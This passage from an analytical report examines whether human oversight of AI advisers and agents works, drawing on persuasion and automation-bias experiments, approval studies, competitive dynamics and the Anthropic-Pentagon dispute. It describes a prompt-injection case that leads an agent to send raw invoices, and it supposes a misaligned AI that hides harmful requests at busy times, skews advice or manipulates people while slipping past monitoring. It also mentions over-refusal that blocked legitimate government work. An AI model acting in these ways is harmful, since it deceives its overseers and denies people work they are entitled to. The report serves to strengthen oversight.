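| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours studying their own transcripts and practising against the AI. This extra preparation narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points in a separate analysis of the first two experiments.

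The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

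The fourth experiment let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

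Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect of AI advice on donations, even at the time. Some of their 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but gave an average of £25.80 after its advice, £28.30 after a person's and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

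The most likely reason the results differ is that Maier and colleagues asked their AI to advise, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to persuade. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it accommodated the other person, and when it named a figure, the average was about £37. This is mildly reassuring about advisers that have no goal of their own, but not about misaligned ones. The studies also differed in other ways, including the sums involved and whether people knew they were talking to an AI.

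*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to misalignment by giving a model a hidden goal. It tested the model on 10,101 people in the UK, US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A company that monitors its AI adviser for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations in which the adviser has the most influence.

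### Advice to future officers

The participants in these studies were members of the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to testing military decision-makers. Its participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

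In the easier trials, where they could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases.

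Training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but they also knew more about AI, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. However, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although the advice was no more likely to be right. A misaligned AI with an excellent test record would benefit from the same trust.

Kahn and colleagues tested random errors rather than deliberate steering, and their participants were cadets, not yet officers. There seems to be no comparable published experiment in which an AI tries to steer serving commanders or grid operators.

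### From donations to dispatch and launch

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale changes a decision only if the person was already fairly close to changing their mind. An officer who is almost certain that an alarm is false would still think so after a shift of that size. Most people have much weaker views on policy questions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of participants who opposed a position before talking to the AI supported it afterward.

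Expertise probably helps people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the topic, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Time pressure could help or hurt, because a leader with ten minutes has less time both to hear arguments and to check them. A human briefer may also present the AI's case, which would remove some of the AI's speed advantage, though people speak much faster than they type.

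Although an AI's persuasive effect fades, it can still sway a decision made right after the advice. Fading matters more for slow judgements, such as an intelligence agency's view of whether a rival is planning a war. Analysts might discuss this with an AI every day for months, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or strengthen it. The agency's view would then shape how a president interprets an alarm. An AI could therefore influence a launch decision more through months of routine analysis than through anything it wrote during the crisis.

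Generator dispatch is different because operators seldom have strong feelings about a schedule. An AI could get a biased one approved with little persuasion, perhaps just by choosing which schedules to show. But the problems with a bad schedule often show up within minutes, while an opinion about a rival's intentions may go untested for years.

### Why institutions may resist

Sceptics can point out that the experiments put one person alone with one persuader. A president considering a launch also hears from generals, and a grid supervisor has written procedures and colleagues in neighbouring control rooms. Rival agencies have reason to look for flaws in each other's advice. Existing commitments also help, because a good argument does not weaken a rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that an AI may be unable to reach the people it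 is meant to persuade, and that its advantage over persuaders who are strangers may not hold against advisers whom people already know and trust.

This is a good argument against fears that a chatbot could quickly persuade a government to go to war. It is weaker against filtering, because rivals who start from the same selected facts may all reach the same wrong conclusion. In August 1964, US officials believed that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. An internal history by Robert Hanyok of the National Security Agency later concluded that there had been no second attack, and that the agency had given officials only the intercepts that supported the claim, apparently to cover up an earlier mistake. President Johnson ordered air strikes and Congress authorised the use of force with only two votes against, although the intelligence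 officers had no authority over either decision.

Resisting good advice can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected that information.

### Remedies

**Recording a judgement first.** If the decider writes down a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, an organisation can measure how much the advice moved it:

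w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose an operator expects demand to rise by 900 MW, then sees the AI's forecast of 1,100 MW and settles on 1,060 MW. Then w is 160/200, or 0.8, which means the operator moved 80% of the way to the AI's figure. In the forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants playing city managers also make a forecast before they see any advice.

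A high w is fine if the AI is usually right, but a w that stays just as high when the AI is wrong is a warning sign. In Maier and colleagues' study, people's first answers strongly predicted their final ones, but everyone who received advice had given a first answer, so the study does not show that recording it made them harder to sway. The method also fails if the AI has already selected the information people use for their first answer.

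**Independent sources** directly raise E, the decider's chance of being informed. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the AI's preference prevails in 45% of cases instead of 72%. The information has to reach the decider without passing through the AI, for example through a phone call to a substation or a display of raw radar data. Maintaining these sources takes money and staff time every day, including the many days when the AI is right.

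Comparing advice from different models can help a person decide what to check. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o, although both came from OpenAI. When models disagree like this, she has reason to look into what the answer depends on. She can learn less from agreement, because the models may share training data or be reading the same corrupted file.

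Averaging the two answers is risky because one AI can skew its answer to offset the other's. If it expects the other to say 900 and wants the average to be 1,100, it can say 1,300. The city manager game includes a test for advice that tries to counteract an outside source in a broadly similar way. The decider should ask why the answers differ before settling on a number in between.

**Showing rejected options** addresses an adviser's control over which options the decision-maker sees. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss who knows nothing about the projects can still refuse to approve any until the subordinate shows her which one would be harmful. This works only if she can verify what he shows her. A grid company could apply the idea by having separate software recheck a random sample of the plans its AI discarded. If the AI showed 3 of 200 plans, and 10 of the other 197 were better than those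 3, checking 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one better plan. It would not find a plan that the AI had never listed.

A long account of every rejected option could also give the AI more room to persuade. The slowed-down AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study suggests limiting how much the adviser may write. In a control room, the AI could fill in a short form with the proposed action, the expected flows, the main risk and the best alternative. The slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, so a length limit reduces the AI's influence without eliminating it.

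When a decision must be made within minutes, an organisation has to make most of these arrangements in advance. A warning centre can decide in peacetime which readings an officer always sees, which explanations the AI must list, and how late the AI's advice may arrive. An officer who has to ask for missing reports during an alarm will probably run out of time.

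## Testing whether human oversight is real

Requiring a person's approval reduces risk only if that person catches errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do this. An organisation that wants to know whether its own approvers catch errors has to test them.

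### Five conditions

An approver who lacks any of the following will tend to let bad actions through.

| Condition | What the approver needs | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence that does not all come from the AI | The request shows a command but not its effects |
| Time | Long enough for a proper check | The company adds more AI agents but no more approvers |
| Competence | Enough skill to do the task without the AI | Skills fade once the AI does the routine work |
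| Power to refuse | A refusal that stops the action | Someone resubmits the request until another person approves it |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusing costs no more than approving | Only refusals need paperwork |

More explanation from the AI does not necessarily give people better information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

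Organisations can penalise refusals without meaning to. Some US agencies have required a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm much easier than disagreeing.

### How automation erodes skill

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask those same people to check the machine. The machine takes over the easy parts, so operators step in only when something difficult happens, and with less recent practice. Bainbridge also noted that even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a process where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

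Some of the best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

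In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents have a similar effect on the people who supervise them. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to keep their skills. They also warn that, because developers train models partly on people's reactions, a tired user who approves a bad action could help teach the model to repeat it. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports.

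### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People who had a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft identification test that West Point cadets later took. They estimated that people with the least background in AI would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The estimate rose to 25% for people who knew a little, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. They explain the rise by arguing that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

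Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A bigger limitation is that participants did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct out of five. Someone who cannot do a task has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so the results may not apply to skilled approvers.

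The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for similar members of the public, and were less likely to accept wrong advice. But when Kahn and colleagues accounted for other differences, practice scores did not predict who accepted wrong advice. Something other than skill at the task may therefore have protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that finding is right, approvers may become less careful as AI improves.

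Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates. But child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green concludes that people generally cannot provide the protection that policies expect of them. His cases mostly involve predictions about people, which are hard to check at the time. A grid operator who can compare a switching plan with live measurements may do better.

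### People approving AI agents' actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested human approval of AI agents' requests. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

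| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effects | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it better could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

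Real approvers might do worse, because bad requests are usually much rarer than one in two. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

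A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of out-of-scope actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) told the assistant to ask first, and they then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions it asked about. Participants reported feeling highly in control whichever system they used.

Not all of those actions were harmful. In the group that approved everything individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome. The 60% figure may therefore understate how well people block the actions they would object to.

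Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they check an AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. A record that an approver opened a file and ran a test is therefore weak evidence of a real check.

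Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only problems, they cannot show how often approval prevents them.

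There is little evidence about the people who approve AI actions in critical systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual.

### Thirty seconds per approval

Suppose one approver handles 960 requests in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 30 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 1% of the requests are wrong and the approver catches 30% of those at that pace, the number that get through is

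960 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.3) = 6.72,

or about seven per shift.

A better screen would help, but it also takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their best design, 960 requests would take almost nine hours. If approvers also refused 14% of good requests, as participants did with that design, someone would have to sort out about 135 mistaken refusals every shift.

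Reviewing fewer requests can stop more errors. Suppose the approver spends two minutes on each of 240 requests and catches 90% of the wrong ones, while the other 720 go ahead unreviewed. If software picks 240 that include 80% of the wrong requests, fewer than three errors get through per shift, compared with between seven and eight if it picks at random. Reviewing only 240 stops more errors than reviewing all 960 as long as the 240 include more than a third of the wrong requests.

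A more accurate AI would also help, even if people checked its requests less carefully. If only 0.1% of requests were wrong and the approver caught just 10% of those, fewer than one error per shift would get through. This estimate is less reassuring if the AI is misaligned, because it might save its harmful requests for the busiest hour.

Hiring more approvers will not help when agents act faster than anyone can read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work either, particularly if the action is irreversible. The remaining option is to set limits in advance, as is done in share trading.

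### Planting errors

A company can add known errors to the requests its approvers review and measure how many they catch. For example, a test team could add a switching plan that would overload a power line. Airports similarly use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

Approvers should know that tests happen but not when. If someone approves a planted test request, separate software has to block the action. Tests of missile warning systems need more caution because simulated attack data caused the NORAD false alarm of 1979. They belong in a simulator with no connection to the live system.

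How many errors does the team need to plant? Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its approvers catch at least 90%. The number of planted errors, n, comes from the same calculation as the number of tests for a safety function, here with a 10% chance of failure:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4.

The team therefore has to plant 29 errors, and the approvers have to catch every one. If they miss one, the team has to plant 46 in total, and if they miss two, 61.

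Even approvers who catch 98% of errors would have only a 56% chance of catching all 29 in this test, so a single miss does not prove that they are bad at the job. Approvers who catch 30% would miss about 20.

With one planted error per 100 requests, an approver who handles 960 requests a shift would see 29 of these errors in about three shifts. An approver who makes only a few decisions a week will have to take most of the tests in a simulator. Testing ten people about three times each is quicker, but it measures only their average, so one careless night-shift approver could go unnoticed.

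Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so the team should include copies of mistakes the AI has made, as well as requests where each step looks acceptable but the result is not. It should plant some errors during busy periods, when approvers are most likely to miss them. It should also count how many good requests approvers refuse, because an approver could catch every error by refusing everything.

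### Drilling without the AI

Planted errors do not show whether people could take over from the AI. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes a way of testing grid operators in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In earlier training with four utilities, a trainer scored operators' understanding of the situation from 1 to 5. The laboratory now also plans to record which displays operators open after an event, such as a generator failure, and compare their steps with an ideal list:

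content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of steps on the list that the operator took, FP the number of extra steps, and FN the number of steps the operator left out. If an operator takes six of the eight listed steps and adds one unnecessary step, the score is 6/9, or 67%. A second score measures whether the operator took the steps in the right order.

If a power company scored its annual exercise without AI in this way, it could detect skill loss from a falling score before an emergency exposed it. The score depends on a good ideal list, and an experienced operator may have sound reasons to depart from the list, so a trainer should discuss differences with the operator before counting them as mistakes.

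### What refusals reveal

A low refusal rate can mean that the AI rarely makes bad requests or that the approvers are not checking. Suppose one company's AI makes bad requests 1% of the time and its approvers catch 30% of them. Another company's AI makes bad requests 0.3% of the time and its approvers catch them all. If nobody refuses a good request, both companies have a refusal rate of 0.3%, or about three refusals in a shift of 960 requests. But the first company's approvers let through about seven bad requests per shift, while the second company's let through none.

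Planting errors resolves this ambiguity. If tests show that approvers catch 30% of errors, three justified refusals suggest there were about ten bad requests.

Setting a minimum refusal rate would not work, because a company could meet it by refusing good requests at random. Green notes that UK and EU guidance takes a similar approach, treating decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

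What happens after a refusal matters as much as how often people refuse. For each refusal, the company should record the reason, whether the refusal turned out to be right, and whether the action went ahead anyway. It should also check whether people who often refuse get worse performance reviews or lose their place on the approval desk. Because these numbers may be small, the company should also use an anonymous survey to ask approvers whether they feel free to say no.

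### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

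These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed high-risk areas, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover military systems, and share trading is not on its list of high-risk uses.

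The two articles cover information, competence and the power to refuse, but they do not set a minimum time per decision or a detection rate, or explicitly protect an approver who refuses. A company could give a well-trained operator a clear display and a stop button but still send that operator 960 requests a shift. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

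### The moral crumple zone

When an approver misses an error, an organisation may blame that person even if its own choices made the mistake likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

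Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use the system.

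Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for failing to guard against driver complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

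A company can clarify responsibility before an accident by recording who decides how many requests each approver gets and who decides what the approver's screen shows. If a manager sets a target of 960 approvals per shift and tests have shown that approvers catch 30% of errors, missing about seven in every ten errors is a foreseeable result of the manager's decision.

### Is nominal oversight worse than none?

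Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm of its own by giving officials a false sense of security about using flawed algorithms and letting them shift blame to junior staff. By this reasoning, nominal oversight could be worse than no oversight.

An approver who misses most errors can be worse than no approver if the organisation responds by letting the AI take more actions. An approver who catches 30% of errors reduces the number that get through by 30% if nothing else changes. But if managers then feel safe enough to let the AI take twice as many actions, 40% more errors get through than with no approver, since 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A 43% increase in actions would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the approver catches only 5% of errors, an increase of just over 5% would cancel it.

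There is little evidence about how often organisations respond this way. Green shows that officials and courts cite human oversight to justify using algorithms. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The ruling does not prove that the court would otherwise have banned the score. Still, the participants in Yan's experiment felt in control even when they blocked only 40% of out-of-scope actions, which suggests that false confidence is easy to create.

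The value of nominal oversight also depends on what would replace it. If the AI would otherwise act alone with the same authority, an approver who catches a few errors is usually better than nobody. But nominal oversight may well be worse than the alternative when a person would otherwise make the decision, because it gives the company an excuse to hand that decision to the AI.

Green would keep the human approver, and proposes that government agencies provide evidence that oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A grid company could gather such evidence by planting errors in tests and measuring how many its approvers catch. If they catch 30%, the company should give the AI only as much authority as it would accept with the other 70% getting through. Until it has tested them, it should assume that they catch none.

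## Holding the limits under competitive pressure

A company or an army may give up even well-tested limits on its AI because a rival gains by doing without them. A simple game shows why this pressure is much stronger in some domains than in others.

### A two-player model

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep a human approval step or automate. Automating gives a side an advantage worth a, which comes at the other's expense, so the other side loses a. Each side that automates also causes accidents that cost both sides c. Compared with a world in which both keep the approval step, the results are:

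| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −a − c, B: a − c |
| A automates | A: a − c, B: −a − c | A: −2c, B: −2c |

If B keeps approval, A gets a − c by automating and 0 by not automating. If B automates, A gets −2c by automating and −a − c by not automating. In both cases A does better by automating whenever a > c, which makes automating A's dominant choice under that condition.

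B faces the same choice, so both automate. Their advantages cancel out and each ends up with −2c, instead of the 0 each would have had if neither had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a = 3 and c = 1, a side that automates alone gains 2 and its rival loses 4, but when both automate, each loses 2.

The game assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Automation can also bring a benefit b at nobody's expense, such as lower fuel costs. A side then automates if a + b > c, and both sides are better off automating than not if b > 2c. So some of the automation that competition produces is worth having.

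### What changes the result

Less burdensome limits reduce a, which is what a side gives up by keeping approval. A firm that checks only new payees and large payments loses much less speed than one that checks every payment. But the reduction may be too small to change either side's choice. If c is 1, automating is still the dominant choice after a falls from 3 to 1.5.

Accidents discourage automation only if people notice them. Suppose a is 0.8 and c is 1, so that both sides should keep approval. If they notice only half of the accident costs, they will act as if c were 0.5 and automate. Liability has the opposite effect. If a side that automates has to compensate its rival for accidents, its cost rises from c to 2c, and it automates only if a > 2c.

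Verification lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose the rivals play the game every year, each year counts 10% less than the one before, and both automate permanently once either discovers that the other has cheated. A side that cheats for d years before discovery gains a − c in each of those years, then loses 2c in every later year. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

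2c · 0.9^d ≥ (a − c) · (1 − 0.9^d).

With a = 3 and c = 1, restraint is the better choice if discovery takes no more than about six and a half years. With a = 10, discovery has to take less than two years. If cheating could win a war outright before anyone discovered it, the threat of a later response would not deter cheating.

### Where the game fits

Armies fit the game well when they compete on speed, as two drone forces might. Trading firms fit it too, since much of a fast trader's gain comes from slower traders, but there are many more players. If 100 firms all automate and each imposes c on everyone, itself included, each firm loses 100c, yet each still automates as long as a > c.

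Utilities don't fit this model well. Most have a territory to themselves, so a is close to zero, and the pressure to automate comes from the savings, b. They can still automate too much, because their blackouts spread to neighbours. If b is between c and 2c, two neighbouring utilities will both automate, although both would be better off if neither did.

Automating nuclear launch brings little advantage. Hidden missile submarines already let a country wait before retaliating, and an accidental launch could destroy both sides. Because a is far below c, keeping a person in charge is the better choice even if the rival automates. But leaders who fear that a first strike would prevent any retaliation will judge a to be much larger, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter.

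In missile defence, by contrast, a ship that waits for human approval to fire may sink, while an interceptor fired by mistake over empty sea does little harm. Governments would probably abandon a treaty that required approval for every interception as soon as they had to fight a battle under it. Mistakes are much more dangerous near friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootings showed, so governments might do better to negotiate where and when to allow automatic firing.

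The game also assumes that both sides know a and c. A government that overestimates the advantage will automate for a gain that does not exist, and its rival may then automate too out of fear.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after insisting that its Claude models not be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute developed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military use had always prohibited both activities. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

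On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can turn scattered records, which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

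The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Another official, Emil Michael, said the company had wanted the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable because a unit that plans around an AI needs to know whether the AI will refuse. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because US policy does not prohibit them and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

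On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Around the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the memo was out of date and apologised for its tone. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

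Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers risks from "any person".

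The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

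Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Neither court decided whether an AI should be allowed to select targets.

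The rulings show how hard it is for a supplier to enforce a limit on a customer. Lin found that the terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model after delivery. The appeals judges focused on what happens before delivery, when Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks. If a supplier can't see how its model is used, a contractual limit depends on the customer keeping its word. Training the model to refuse removes that dependence, but can block work the supplier never meant to prevent. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

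A supplier that is alone in keeping a limit may also fail to change what the customer does. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal could keep AI out of autonomous weapons only if the other vendors also refused or if Claude was hard to replace. Anthropic had some bargaining power of the second kind, since other parts of the government kept discussing using its Mythos model for cybersecurity after the ban.

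The government also made keeping a limit more expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In the game, a penalty P for keeping a limit changes the condition for giving it up from a > c to a + P > c. Other suppliers now have a reason to give up a limit even when the contract alone would not justify it.

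### Losing control without deciding to

The Pentagon dispute involved a decision that people could see and contest, but competition may also erode human control through many small changes that nobody thinks are worth contesting. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries works like natural selection, so the AI systems that spread will be those that are good at gaining influence, even if their developers would have preferred more cautious ones.

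*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over institutions even if no AI seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people lose the means to make them. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers might use their profits to lobby for laws that favour more automation.

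Suppose a grid company reserves 100 decisions for its operators, and each year hands over 5% of those that remain, choosing the ones on which its AI has the best record. About 60 reserved decisions remain after ten years and 36 after twenty. Each step may be well justified, yet no one ever decides that the AI should run the grid. A board that reviews only the latest change would probably approve them all. It could instead set a minimum number of decisions that operators must keep, or a minimum time they must be able to run the grid without the AI.

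Well-aligned AI does not by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma, though it might make agreements easier to negotiate. People who still owned the companies and elected the governments could ask AI advisers to warn them, which would help if the problem were ignorance. But an adviser that faithfully serves one company may tell it to automate before its rival does.

Another reply is that societies also take authority back from machines, as when regulators tightened the rules after the Flash Crash and the 737 MAX accidents. But those changes followed sudden disasters, and a slow loss of skill or bargaining power may not prompt a correction until the loss is hard to reverse.

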